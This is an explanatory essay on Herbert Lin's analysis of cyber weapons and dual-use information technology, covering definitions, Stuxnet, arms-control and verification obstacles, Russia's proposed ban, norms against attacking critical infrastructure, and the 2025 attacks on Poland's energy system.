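# Herb Lin on governing cyber weapons and dual-use information technology

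## What Lin means by a cyber weapon

Cyber weapons are programs and techniques for getting into other people's computer systems and doing things the owners would not want, such as erasing files, halting a service or copying secrets. Criminals, lone hackers and governments use them. Unlike nuclear and biological weapons, they have no treaty of their own. Since the late 1990s, diplomats, lawyers and engineers have argued over whether states could restrain them through treaties, shared expectations about how states should behave, or export controls. Herbert Lin, an American scholar of cyber policy, has worked on that question since the 2000s.

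Lin trained as a physicist. According to his Stanford University profile, *Herbert Lin*, he took his doctorate at MIT, worked on defence policy and arms control for the US House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990, then directed studies of information technology and public policy at the National Research Council, an advisory body of the US National Academies, until 2014. He now holds posts at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and at the Hoover Institution.

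Lin explains the term most fully in a chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published in 2016. Robert Rosner's *Preface* traces the project to workshops in 2012 and a larger meeting at Stanford in January 2013; the authors then brought papers to a meeting in Chicago in March 2015 and revised them afterwards. The volume compares nuclear technology, covered by James Acton, biological technology, covered by Elisa Harris, and information technology, covered by Lin. Harris's *Introduction* lists the questions they share, including what controls exist, who has a stake in them, and how each technology's technical features help or hinder control.

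In *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, Lin applies the term "cyber weapon" to applications of information technology "designed and intended to create specific negative effects" on the victim's machines and networks, or on the information they hold, carry or process. He includes research towards such applications, and adds that people must be able to use them for good purposes as well as harmful ones.

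The negative effects come in three kinds. Harm to integrity changes data or how a computer works, so that it no longer behaves as its users expect. Harm to availability prevents users from getting a service when they expect it. In 2007, such an attack kept Estonians off government, news and banking websites for an extended period. Harm to confidentiality exposes information that its holders expected to keep secret, such as the roughly 22 million personnel records whose theft the US Office of Personnel Management revealed in 2015.

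Lin calls the use of a cyber weapon against integrity or availability a cyberattack. He calls a use that compromises confidentiality cyber exploitation, which is espionage by computer, though newspapers tend to call both an attack. A cyberattack can also affect whatever the computer controls, such as a generator, a radar or a chemical plant. Exploitation leaves the target machine working as before. The owner of a copied Social Security number still has it, unlike the owner of a stolen ten-dollar bill. Lin says the vast majority of past uses of cyber weapons have been exploitation.

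### Penetration and payload

For Lin, a cyber weapon has two parts, a means of penetration and a payload. Penetration requires a route into the target system, such as the internet or physical access, and a vulnerability, which may be an accidental bug or a flaw planted by an insider. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the supplier does not yet know about it and so has had no time to fix it. The payload acts once the weapon is inside. It may erase or alter files, copy itself to other systems, or do several things at different times, and its owner can sometimes update it remotely. A human operator with remote access may also do the payload's work by hand.

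Lin notes that a cyber weapon's ability to penetrate a target tends not to last, because using a vulnerability usually reveals it, and the same weapon may fail once the victim has made repairs. It is also hard to cause large and lasting damage with a single weapon, because different kinds of target need different attacks and victims quickly fix whatever has hurt them badly.

Stuxnet, the program that destroyed about one thousand Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, had elaborate versions of both parts. Many observers hold the United States, and possibly Israel, responsible. *Cyber Weapons and Export Control* (Herr and Rosenzweig, 2015) describes how Stuxnet reached the computers that managed the centrifuges at Natanz, which had no direct link to the internet. It spread within a local network by at least five techniques, with the help of two zero-day exploits. One technique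 was a specially formed print request that delivered Stuxnet's code to the receiving computer in place of a page to print. The program travelled on USB sticks to reach the isolated machines. It became active only where it found the right version of a Siemens control system.

One module of Stuxnet's payload changed the centrifuges' speed, and another opened and closed the valves that controlled the flow of uranium gas to them. Both hastened metal fatigue, which took effect over several months. A third module fed normal readings to the control software so that the staff would notice nothing until the machines broke down. Writing such a payload takes knowledge of centrifuges as well as computers, and sometimes an accurate replica of the target to test it on. Lin cites a *New York Times* report that Stuxnet's makers tested it at Dimona, the Israeli nuclear complex in the Negev desert.

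If the makers had kept the print requests and the USB sticks but attached a payload that copied the plant's blueprints, the break-in would have been the same but the result would have been espionage. This is why Lin holds that the payload alone determines whether a weapon is used for attack or espionage. Defensive software may recognise an intruder by the signature of its penetration mechanism before the payload has arrived or while it is dormant. The victim cannot know the payload's effects until it runs or until all of it is available to analyse. So a victim who finds an intruder usually cannot be certain whether it is meant to destroy or to steal.

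Espionage also helps prepare attacks. A cyber weapon generally requires accurate, detailed and recent information about its target, which other cyber weapons can help gather. Lin imagines a Nation A that means well and breaks into Nation B's systems during a crisis to learn what B intends to do. B may well take the intrusion for the prelude to an attack. Lawyers who advise the intruding side also have trouble telling espionage from other operations. In *Easier Said than Done*, Brown and Metcalf (2014) call the distinction artificial and find it hard to determine which cyber actions count as espionage.

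The victim also has to work out who sent the intruder, a task that specialists call attribution. Rosner writes that it "may be practically impossible" for information technology. Lin is less pessimistic, though he grants that users of cyber weapons can plausibly deny having used them in many circumstances. He thinks confident attribution is hardest when the weapon is new, so that investigators have no earlier case to compare it with; the attacker has kept the operation perfectly secret, so that they have no other intelligence; and the victim needs an answer quickly. When these conditions do not hold, attribution is often much easier.

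In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and says that the relevant one depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Some of these can be easier to establish than others. Most observers believe that the attack on Estonia originated in Russia, but it is less clear whether the Russian government ordered it. In 2014, however, the United States indicted five named Chinese soldiers for industrial espionage and publicly blamed North Korea for a destructive attack on Sony Pictures. Both actions are hard to reconcile with Rosner's "practically impossible".

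### Harmful effects and harmful purposes

The term "dual-use" in the volume's title has two meanings. In the traditional meaning, which officials use in export rules, an item is dual-use if it has both civil and military applications. Harris notes that the European Commission and the US government use the term this way. In the life sciences, it refers to technology that is intended for benefit but can be misused for harm. Lin adopts this second meaning.

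Lin uses the example of a gun to explain how something designed to have negative effects can be beneficial. Its makers design it to hurt people and damage objects, but it can benefit society when the police use it. The effect is harmful either way, while the purpose depends on the user. Similarly, a program that disables a computer's encryption serves a good purpose when the police, with proper authority, use it against a criminal's machine, and a bad one when a criminal uses it to get at a company's business plans.

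The analogy works less well between states, as Lin recognises. There is a settled consensus that anyone who uses a biological weapon is in the wrong, but there is no similar consensus about cyber weapons. Nation A regards its own spying on Nation B as beneficial and B's spying on A as harmful, and B believes the opposite. Lin makes the same point about spam, which amounts to a denial-of-service attack on most recipients, although the senders profit and a few recipients want the goods. The spam example probably hurts his terminology more than it helps, because if junk mail comes close to meeting the definition, "weapon" covers a great deal that no arms-control negotiator would bother with.

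Perhaps the most important good use of cyber weapons, in Lin's view, is testing defences. Someone who has strengthened a system needs to attack it to find out whether the changes worked, and knowing offensive techniques helps in designing the defence. Those who refrain from building such tools have no assurance that others will do the same. A ban on possessing cyber weapons would therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

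Lin argues that information technology as a whole is not dual-use, just as physics and biology are not. Each has a broad range of applications, and only some of them cause concern. Criminals use pencils and walkie-talkies, which are also information technology, but the public has shown little concern about it. Lin adds that programming is a medium of expression, quoting the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who compared the programmer to a poet. He finds it hard to imagine meaningful governance of such a medium.

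Later in the same chapter, in discussing export rules, Lin writes that information technology is "inherently dual-use". This does not contradict his earlier point, because the term now has a different meaning. Export law is concerned with technology that has both civil and military uses, as almost any computer does. The life scientists are concerned with the chance of harmful misuse, which depends on the particular program.

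### How wide should the definition be?

In a note, Lin calls the word "weapon" not entirely satisfactory, because in other settings a weapon is usually something that destroys or damages people or objects. He says he knows of no better word, though, and that many others are worse.

The main difficulty with Lin's definition is that it includes spying tools. *Limiting the undesired impact of cyber weapons* (2017), by Lin and the computer scientists Bellovin and Landau, also gives a cyber weapon a penetration part and a payload that may destroy data or extract it. The security specialist Dave Aitel reviewed a draft in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). He objected that the definition groups extracting data, which he said is never an attack, with activities that clearly are attacks. He also found "penetration and payload" far too simple, because a real operation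 involves gaining a first foothold, persisting, gaining higher privileges, moving from machine to machine and more. This second objection is fair as engineering but does little to weaken Lin's account, because most of the extra steps are further work on access and the payload still decides the harm.

Herr and Rosenzweig offer a definition that meets it. They divide malicious software into a propagation method, exploits and a payload (the first two roughly make up what Lin calls penetration), and they reserve "cyber weapon" for software whose payload can destroy. The destruction may be digital, such as deleting data or disrupting a critical network service, or physical. In a test at Idaho National Laboratory, for example, an attack through the control system of a multi-ton generator shook the machine until it was wrecked. They argue that using software to steal data is no more the use of a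 weapon than stealing paper files is, and that a definition that includes espionage is too broad to be useful. In Lin's terms, their definition covers attacks on integrity and availability but not on confidentiality.

A rule that used Herr and Rosenzweig's definition would leave most of what intruders do ungoverned. It would not apply to the theft of the 22 million personnel records or to the surveillance software of firms such as Hacking Team, although Herr and Rosenzweig acknowledge that repressive governments often use such software against dissidents. They would still treat exploits, which both spies and saboteurs need, as dual-use goods for export purposes. Intrusion software that has so far only been used to spy is a harder case. If its owner can send it a destructive payload later, the access is a large part of the danger, but under their definition access alone is not a weapon.

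Lin's definition leaves out much less. He deliberately excludes defensive software. The definition also excludes propaganda, which acts on people rather than their machines, although Russia's broader term "information weapon" would include it. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover accidents either, because it depends on design and intention. For example, Robert Morris meant his self-spreading program of 1988 to copy itself onto each computer only once, but an error made it copy itself many times and crash the machines it reached, about 6,000 of them, or a tenth of the internet at the time. The drawback of Lin's broad definition is that any rule on "cyber weapons" in his sense would also apply to espionage, which most states practise and regard as beneficial when they do it themselves.

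Some international lawyers use a narrower definition than Herr and Rosenzweig. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, requires injury, death or damage to objects, and counts a loss of function as damage only if someone has to replace components or reinstall the system. Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, consider this too limited. They read it as covering Stuxnet (which they say destroyed some two thousand machines, twice Lin's figure) but not Shamoon, the program that wiped some thirty thousand computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. They may be wrong about Shamoon, because Lin reports that the attack erased operating systems as well as data, and a computer without an operating system needs a reinstallation. Shamoon is in any case a weapon under Lin's definition and under Herr and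 Rosenzweig's.

Nearly all of these definitions are hard to apply before a program has been used. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) surveyed them, found none that was internationally binding, and observed that most depend on what the attacker intended or what the tool did. An investigator can judge that after an incident, but an inspector cannot judge it with any confidence beforehand. Lin's phrase "designed and intended" has this weakness. A test based on a destructive payload has it to a lesser degree, because someone still has to decide what the payload is for. Reinhold and Reuter would look instead at features that can be assessed before use, such as code tailored to a specific target, an update mechanism or a dedicated test facility.

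A site like Dimona might reveal a weapon, but many cyber weapons need no such site because the computers on which people can write them are everywhere. Lin points out that high-school students have been finding ways into computer systems for many years, and that he was once one of them.

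## A treaty to limit cyber weapons

A state that fears cyber weapons can strengthen its own computers' defences. In *Arms Control in Cyberspace*, published in World Politics Review in 2012, Lin pointed out that such defences reduce threats but never eliminate them, and that they work against particular techniques, no matter who uses them. An arms-control agreement would instead try to change what the adversary does. Lin saw many obstacles to such an agreement and thought progress might be slower than some observers would like.

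A National Research Council committee had examined the idea in 2009 in *Alternative Futures*, a chapter of a report Lin co-edited on American cyberattack capabilities. The committee took no position on whether limits were desirable, but asked what an agreement could achieve if all parties complied and how anyone would know whether they had.

### What a treaty could achieve

In traditional arms-control theory, agreements have three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive, and to save money on weapons and defences.

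A cyber agreement could make war less likely in two ways. Hotlines, advance warnings and other confidence-building measures might stop an accident or a misread intrusion from starting a conflict. And if a country had to disable the enemy's systems with a cyberattack before it could attack physically, a promise to give up cyberattacks might prevent the physical attack too. The committee thought such cases might well be rare, since the attacker may have other ways to cause the same disruption.

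Limits on targets could make a war less destructive and reduce the risk of escalation to physical or even nuclear attack. This works only if attackers can confine the effects of their weapons, which Robert Morris failed to do with his worm in 1988. The United States had a particular interest in such limits because it depended on information technology more than any likely opponent. Some people concluded that American restraint would help to make cyberattacks illegitimate. Others replied that rivals would build the weapons whatever the United States did.

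The committee thought limits on acquisition would save hardly any money because cyber weapons are "so inexpensive in the first place". And even with a promise from one adversary, the United States would still have to defend itself against everyone else.

Lin later described the costs quite differently. *Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons*, from December 2016, responded to an article by Max Smeets for the Council on Foreign Relations, which had argued that these weapons lose their effect so quickly that a state must produce them continuously. Lin thought the cost was even higher. Unlike extra tanks, extra copies of a program give an attacker no more power, so nearly all the money goes into research and development. The developer cannot spread that cost over many targets, because a small change in a target's configuration can defeat the weapon, and two almost identical targets may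 need different weapons. The attacker must also prepare routes into many systems that it may never attack, gather enough intelligence to estimate the harm to civilians, and sometimes build a test site. Lin gave no figures and said that some would be very hard to extract from security budgets.

The committee and Lin were describing the costs of different things. Copying an existing program costs nothing, and a simple attack tool costs little. A weapon that commanders can rely on against a particular air-defence network may cost a great deal, although AI systems that find and exploit flaws are now making part of the research cheaper. A treaty might therefore save money for the few states that maintain such weapons, but probably less than Lin's list suggests, because the same intelligence agencies serve many other purposes and the states would still have to defend themselves against outsiders.

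### Verifying a ban on acquisition

Parties to a treaty against developing, testing or producing cyber weapons would want verification, meaning some way to gain confidence that the others were complying. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) finds that existing treaties rely on four methods: checking where things are, counting them, measuring them against a threshold, and tracing their trade. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, count and seal equipment, install cameras and take samples of nuclear material. Most of these methods depend on there being physical objects to inspect, but a program has no fixed location, and its owner can copy it endlessly and send it abroad over an ordinary internet connection.

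The National Academies committee considered what a state would need to cheat on a treaty and found nothing that inspectors could usefully monitor. The hardware is on sale at Staples and Best Buy, and much of the knowledge and code is on the internet. A treaty could not restrict expertise either, because defending networks takes much the same skills as attacking them. An attack team is also far smaller than the organisation a country needs for large-scale defence, so a government could easily hide the team inside that organisation. The committee concluded that no inspection regime that states would accept had a meaningful chance of finding attack software.

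Cyber weapons are also easy to hide on the computer itself. Reinhold and Reuter describe encrypted "hidden volumes", which look like free disk space to anyone without the right software and password. Even finding an attack tool might not prove a violation, because companies and governments use such tools to test their own defences. The expensive weapons in Lin's article are a partial exception, because a replica of a power station is harder to hide than a program. But its owner could say, perhaps truthfully, that the replica was for testing defences.

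### Verifying a ban on use

A treaty could instead allow cyber weapons but restrict their use. The parties might promise not to attack one another's financial systems or power grids, or at least not to do so first. The committee suggested that states could label protected systems electronically, much as websites use a robots.txt file to tell search engines which pages to skip. It also summarised a convention drafted by Davis Brown, a former military lawyer, which would have prohibited attacks by patriotic hackers and any weapon that nobody could make harmless after the war.

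An attacker can ignore an electronic label, just as a soldier can fire on an ambulance marked with a red cross. Nothing a state learns in peacetime can guarantee that its opponent will show restraint in war. The committee still saw some value in a promise not to carry out certain attacks, because it would discourage armed forces from training for them and because fear of retaliation might deter a first strike.

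Private hackers would make a treaty harder to carry out. Earlier arms-control agreements assumed that only governments had the weapons being limited. With cyber weapons, a government might spare its enemy's power grid while its own citizens attacked the grid without permission. To comply, two countries at war might each have to use their police against people who were trying to help them win, which the committee called "somewhat bizarre". It expected governments to be more willing to do this before a war, when they still wanted to avoid escalation. Terrorists and criminal groups would be unlikely to respect an agreement between states.

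If the attacker can conceal its identity, the victim also cannot hold anyone to the agreement. The committee considered a separate, more secure network for critical services, open only to users who proved their identity. Its builders would have to prevent any connection to the ordinary internet, keep the cost savings of today's internet, and find a way to stop intruders from taking over the trusted machines.

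Many critics regard an agreement without verification as fatally flawed, because they expect the United States to honour it and its adversaries to cheat. The committee offered the Biological Weapons Convention as a counterexample. That treaty has no verification provisions, yet it sets a standard of acceptable conduct, and its members must at least keep their stated policies consistent with it. CounterPunch's *Cyber Arms Control Pipedreams* (2015) instead cites the treaty as an example of Cold War arms control that did not work out. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention. This history shows that an unverified norm can last, but not that it will restrain a determined government. A cyber norm would also start out weaker, since there is no consensus that using a cyber weapon is wrong in itself.

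Another difficulty is timing, because the committee observed that arms control often suffers from a "too-early/too-late problem". At first, states can foresee that they may want an agreement, but the technology and military doctrine are too immature for them to write one. Both then advance quickly, and by the time anyone notices, the states have too much at stake in the weapons to give them up. It was probably already too late to ban possession of cyber weapons by 2015. Lin records that by then the American, British and Dutch governments had all publicly described offensive cyber capabilities as part of their military plans.

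### Spying and stockpiles

On 26 February 2015 the *New York Times* published an editorial, "Arms Control for a Cyberage", which called for negotiated limits on the cyber arms race, like those in Cold War treaties. It also repeated President Obama's remark that cyber weapons have no clear line between offence and defence. Princeton CITP's *A clear line between offense and defense* disputes this, arguing that a better kind of defence makes systems safer without breaking into the enemy's networks. The distinction between these activities is fair, but it does not extend to the skills they require.

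Rosenzweig (2015), in *Problems with Cyber Arms Control*, objected the same day that nobody had defined a cyber weapon. He wrote that people recognise one only when someone uses it, and "you can't have a post-use arms control treaty". This is a good argument against a ban on possession, but it is less persuasive against a ban on use, because the parties would judge events after they happened, as they do with breaches of the laws of war.

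Lin added two objections in Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)*. He wrote that nuclear weapons are ultimately useful only for exploding, but the techniques for breaking into a computer serve both destruction and theft. A state that agreed to limit destructive cyber weapons would therefore also have to limit its spying. Lin thought any state highly unlikely to do so, because cyber espionage is so productive. International law does not forbid espionage, and Lin's 2016 chapter quotes W. Hays Parks, a former Defense Department lawyer, who wrote that no one had ever seriously proposed that it should.

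Lin's point is very strong against any limit on penetration tools. It is less strong against a limit on destructive use, because a state could in principle keep spying inside a rival's power grid while promising never to switch the power off. However, a rival that found an intruder in its grid would have only that promise as evidence that the intruder was there just to spy. The rival might accept the promise in quiet times but give it little weight in a crisis, when it would matter most.

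Lin also objected that matching reductions in cyber weapons would make no sense. In the nuclear arms race, each side built more weapons because the other side had more, so both could agree on a ceiling. But a state that collects zero-day vulnerabilities wants as many as it can find, regardless of how many its rivals have. Lin thought each country should decide whether offensive capabilities served its own net interest. If they did, it should stockpile as many vulnerabilities as possible, and if not, it should stop stockpiling them.

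The stockpiles can stay useful for years. Reinhold and Reuter cite a RAND study which found that zero-day exploits survive for 6.9 years on average, and that other people publicly disclose only about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile within a year. Lin is surely right that no ceiling on numbers could work, if only because nobody could count the flaws. But states can still react to one another. Reinhold and Reuter argue that governments which feel threatened by foreign cyber forces have reason to set up their own programmes to keep pace, a kind of action and reaction that shows in budgets and military commands more than in numbers of flaws. Lin allowed that arms-control measures other than numerical limits might be worth considering.

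### Russia's proposed ban

Russia has sought international rules on "information weapons" since 1998. In September of that year its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the effect of such weapons "may be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction". Russia also introduced a General Assembly resolution on information security, which it sponsored alone until China and seven other states joined as sponsors in 2006.

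In 2000 Russia submitted draft principles to the United Nations. Under these principles, states would refrain from developing, creating or using means of damaging another state's information systems, and from adopting doctrines for information war. The UN would create a legal basis for classifying information weapons, restricting traffic in them and prohibiting their development and use, with a mechanism to monitor compliance. The National Academies committee read the proposal as an outright prohibition, which would have all the verification problems of a ban on acquisition.

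Governments disagreed mainly over how to define an information weapon. Russia's definition covered both damage to computer systems and the "massive psychological manipulation of a population" to destabilise society and the state. Its draft principles also opposed manipulating information flows to erode a society's traditional cultural and moral values, wording that could plausibly cover a foreign news report. Lin explains that Russia and China want authority to limit the information that reaches their populations, which conflicts directly with Western traditions of free speech. As a result, governments have been at a stalemate for many years.

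The dispute is also technical, because the internet carries data without regard to meaning and so treats a newspaper and a malicious program alike. Recipients can block data they don't want fairly easily, but a government that wants to block it against their wishes has to put controls inside the network. Lin warns that such changes could help break the internet into separate parts that may not work together.

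There were also doubts about how far the supporters of a ban would restrain themselves. The committee reported a widespread belief that Russia was developing cyberattack capabilities regardless of what it told the UN. The committee expected China to resist any limits, because Chinese strategists saw information warfare as a way to offset American military superiority. China nevertheless joined Russia and four Central Asian states in a Russian-drafted agreement on information security in June 2009. It may have done so because the agreement, as Lin reads it, does not require signatories to refrain from any particular action. A May 2015 agreement between China and Russia went somewhat further. The legal scholar Elaine Korzak notes that two of its sentences, taken together, could be read as prohibiting the two countries from carrying out computer attacks against each other.

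### Why nuclear and biological weapons are easier to control

The usual models for a cyber treaty are the agreements on nuclear and biological weapons. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, ranks nuclear technology as the easiest of the three to govern, followed by biological technology and then information technology. Much of the difference comes from choke points, which are scarce materials, facilities or skills through which governments can exercise control. The table draws on her comparison.

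| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key materials | Highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium | More than 125 listed pathogens and toxins, with new ones emerging | Nothing special beyond a computer |
| Who has the means | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Public and private laboratories in many countries | Almost anyone |
| Hardest step | Making the material | Making a usable weapon and spreading the agent | None for simple weapons; advanced ones remain challenging |
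| Worst effects | Mass death and destruction | Mass death | Large economic damage; deaths only indirectly |
| Treaty against weapons development | Partial | Yes | No |
| International oversight of civil activities | Yes | No | No |

Maurer (2018) objects that the nuclear controls did not come about by themselves. In 1945 the technology was new, its limits were unknown and the prospects for arms control looked poor. Governments then deliberately created the technologies, organisations and norms that control required. The objection is useful, but those governments could restrict scarce materials, uranium and plutonium, and diplomacy cannot make computers scarce. Litwak and King (2015), in *Arms Control in Cyberspace*, similarly conclude that Cold War methods are necessary in cyberspace but that differences between the two domains limit what they can do.

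Lin's 2016 chapter gives four reasons why there is so little governance of cyber weapons:

- The underlying technology is everywhere, and cyber weapons are too easy to create.
- Governments find them too useful to give up or even to curb.
- Using one does not necessarily cross a dangerous threshold. Many uses are pranks or annoyances, so it is hard to build a taboo against the act itself, and even the worst uses do not threaten human existence as nuclear or biological weapons might.
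- People can acquire the necessary expertise in so many ways that no set of controls could stop them.

Lin concludes that "the future is grim".

The ban on biological weapons suggests that a weapon's usefulness matters most in whether states will agree to give it up. States accepted that ban without any international inspection, so weak verification does not by itself rule out a treaty. But Lin notes that biological weapons were, for much of their history, widely considered unpredictable and of limited value in combat, since they might infect the attacker's own side. Many governments were therefore giving up something they did not much want, whereas cyber weapons are in daily use.

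Harris draws a compatible lesson, that governments accept limits when many lives are at risk or when they get something valuable in return. States without nuclear weapons, for instance, insisted on access to civil nuclear technology. Access to computers can't serve as a similar incentive, because states can get them without signing a treaty.

### The case for a convention

Supporters of a convention answer much of this by proposing to prohibit certain uses of cyber weapons, such as attacks on civilian targets or first use in a conflict, rather than possession. The parties would check compliance only after an incident. Under this design, it matters much less that the weapons are easy to make or the skills easy to learn. A treaty could also supply the missing threshold by specifying how much damage, and to what, counts as an armed attack. Regular review conferences could keep the rules up to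 date, as they do for biological weapons.

To check compliance after an incident, the parties still need to know who was responsible. Supporters propose a joint body for attribution, modelled on the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty is not in force, but it provides for 337 monitoring facilities whose data go to all members, including those that could not collect or analyse such data themselves. A cyber equivalent would gather forensic evidence and publish findings that other states might trust more than an accusation from the United States or China. It would work slowly, which supporters see as an advantage because it would give both sides time to avoid escalation. However, some of the best evidence comes from secret intelligence, which governments are reluctant to share.

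The convention could also require each state to act against hackers on its territory, and offer members technical training and help after a serious attack. These benefits would give poorer states a reason to join, which partly addresses Harris's point about rewards. They would do less to attract the major powers, which already have the expertise and have more to give up. Supporters recognise that those powers' wish to keep their advantage may be the main barrier.

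In their work on the technical side of verification, Reinhold and Reuter argue that people designed cyberspace and can therefore change it to make monitoring easier. They suggest measuring a facility from outside, by its electricity use, cooling, network bandwidth, connections to other networks and number of staff. A sudden increase might reveal a new cyber unit. The security firm Mandiant cited similar evidence, including the growth of network capacity in Beijing, to support its conclusion that the Chinese army had a cyber unit there. Any fixed limit would need revision, because the same amount of electricity provides more computing power every few years.

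For closer monitoring, logs would record which addresses a network exchanged data with, when and how much, as well as any use of anonymising services or known exploits. Each entry would carry a cryptographic signature that depended on the entries before it, so nobody could alter one without invalidating all those that followed. Monitors could not detect zero-day exploits directly, but they could search the stored records once a flaw became known, perhaps years later.

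These measures would weaken the claim that nothing in cyberspace can be verified. They could show that a large facility was growing, and they might help to establish what a monitored network had done. They would not reveal a small team working on unmonitored machines, so the committee's case against a ban on acquisition stands. Lin's objection about espionage also applies, because an accurate log of a government's connections would show foreign inspectors where its spies had been. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that the records could contain secret information. They propose removing some of the detail, for example by storing a network's address but not the individual machine's, although each removal would leave the other parties less to check.

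## Norms against attacking critical infrastructure

A norm is an expectation about how states should behave, and it may or may not be law. Governments can adopt one without a treaty or an agreement on how to verify compliance. In a May 2015 speech in Seoul, US Secretary of State John Kerry set out five principles for conduct online in peacetime. He did not call them norms, but Lin says they are norms by any conventional definition.

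Kerry's first principle was that no country should carry out or knowingly support online activity that deliberately damages another country's critical infrastructure or impedes its use. Critical infrastructure means systems the public depends on, such as power, water and telecommunications. The other principles would protect the teams that respond to computer incidents and forbid the theft of business secrets for commercial gain. States should also curb malicious activity from their own soil and help the victims of attacks, under the same principles.

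In July 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended a similar norm to the United Nations. Unlike Kerry's, their version covered only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Read strictly, the UN norm forbids nothing that was lawful before. It singles out one kind of unlawful act as especially unacceptable, and its reach depends on how international law applies to cyber operations.

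### How much the norm forbids

Lin first objects that Kerry did not define critical infrastructure. In the United States, the official category covers well over half of the economy. The UN experts gave no definition either, and ten years later the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) still left each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. An attacker can't be sure what is off limits, and a government could designate almost everything. Everyone agrees that power stations are critical, so the problem is worst in borderline cases such as film studios.

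Kerry also did not say how much damage the norm forbids, and Lin uses two extreme cases to show why this matters. Lin says the law of armed conflict already prohibits an attack that causes critical infrastructure to collapse across a whole country, because the harm to civilians would probably be out of proportion to the military gain. But he finds it hard to imagine that Kerry meant to prohibit a small attack on a single generator that powers a military base. The Pentagon's cyber strategy, published a month before the speech, expressly kept the option of disrupting an adversary's "military-related critical infrastructure".

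The first case needs a small correction, because the rule about proportionate harm governs armed conflict and Kerry was offering principles for peacetime. A peacetime attack that brought down a national power grid would more naturally fall under the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Lin's conclusion still holds, since the norm adds little at either extreme. But the norm could make a difference in the wide range between them, which includes peacetime attacks that hit civilian services but are too small to count as a use of force.

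Lin's remaining objections concern cheating. A promise removes a declared threat, but the owner of a power station cannot rely on it, so the station's defences must be as strong as before. This is true, though the owner needs most of those defences against criminals anyway. Lin also argues that a state which breaks its promise faces political consequences only if evidence convinces third parties, and such evidence is hard to find.

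### The attack on Poland's energy system

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked about thirty Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

The attacks largely failed. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity, and the heat stayed on, according to the Polish team's findings, quoted by The Hacker News (2026). In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that hackers had also attacked a second heat and power plant that December, using a previously unseen route that involved a private gateway to a mobile network.

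These attacks fall between Lin's two extremes. The targets were civilian, Poland was not at war, and the public did not lose heat or electricity. The UN wording covers deliberate damage as well as interrupted services, so the norm probably applies. But it sets no threshold, so a government that wanted to excuse the attacks could say they harmed nobody.

Investigators agreed that a Russian agency was responsible for the attack on Poland's power grid, but disagreed about which one. The security firms ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, while the Polish team pointed to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. Britain and the European Union later formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16, as SC Media UK's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* reports. The sanctions they announced against Russian cyber operations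 covered more than thirty people and organisations, according to The Record.

The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* describes the sanctions as a response to acts that violated international law and established norms of state behaviour, and the European Union called on Russia to follow the UN framework. The norm did not prevent the attack, but the victims could use its agreed language to condemn it. Russia also suffered some political damage, so Lin's argument about deniability is too pessimistic for this case.

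His argument is stronger where a government works through outsiders. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025) concludes that Z-Pentest, a pro-Russian group with links to the Russian state, carried out a destructive attack on a Danish water utility in 2024. In the American legal view, a state is responsible for outsiders who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and "links" may not meet that test. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) finds that Russia often escapes legal responsibility in this way, though other states can still prosecute the individual hackers.

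### Whether international law applies

No treaty governs cyber weapons, so governments have had to decide whether older law covers them. The UN Charter forbids the use of force and allows self-defence against an armed attack, but defines neither term. A state that suffers a lesser wrong may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop. The victim must know which state was responsible, and its response must not amount to a use of force. In wartime, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

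The US government said in 2012 that these rules apply in cyberspace. In 2013 a UN group of experts from fifteen countries, including China and Russia, agreed that international law, and in particular the Charter, "is applicable". Lin cautions that the experts were only making a recommendation, and that the General Assembly took note of their report without accepting any specific part of it.

The 2015 group's wording was weaker. The group recalled in its report that "the Charter applies in its entirety", in a passage about the right of states to take measures consistent with international law. Some commentators saw this as an implicit acceptance of the 2013 conclusion. Lin thought it much less clear, and feared that China and possibly Russia were backing away from that conclusion. In November 2015, the leaders of the G20 countries, which include China and Russia, affirmed in a statement from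 their summit in Turkey that international law applies to states' use of information technology.

Lin regarded this statement as authoritative because national leaders themselves had endorsed it. It eased some of his concerns, though he would not say that a consensus had begun to form. His general outlook had changed little since 2012.

States have since gone further than Lin expected on the basic principle. A UN working group open to all member states adopted a 2025 report by consensus, reaffirming that international law applies in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly endorsed the report without a vote in its resolution *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025). Governments are much less clear about how the law applies. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states have published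 their positions.

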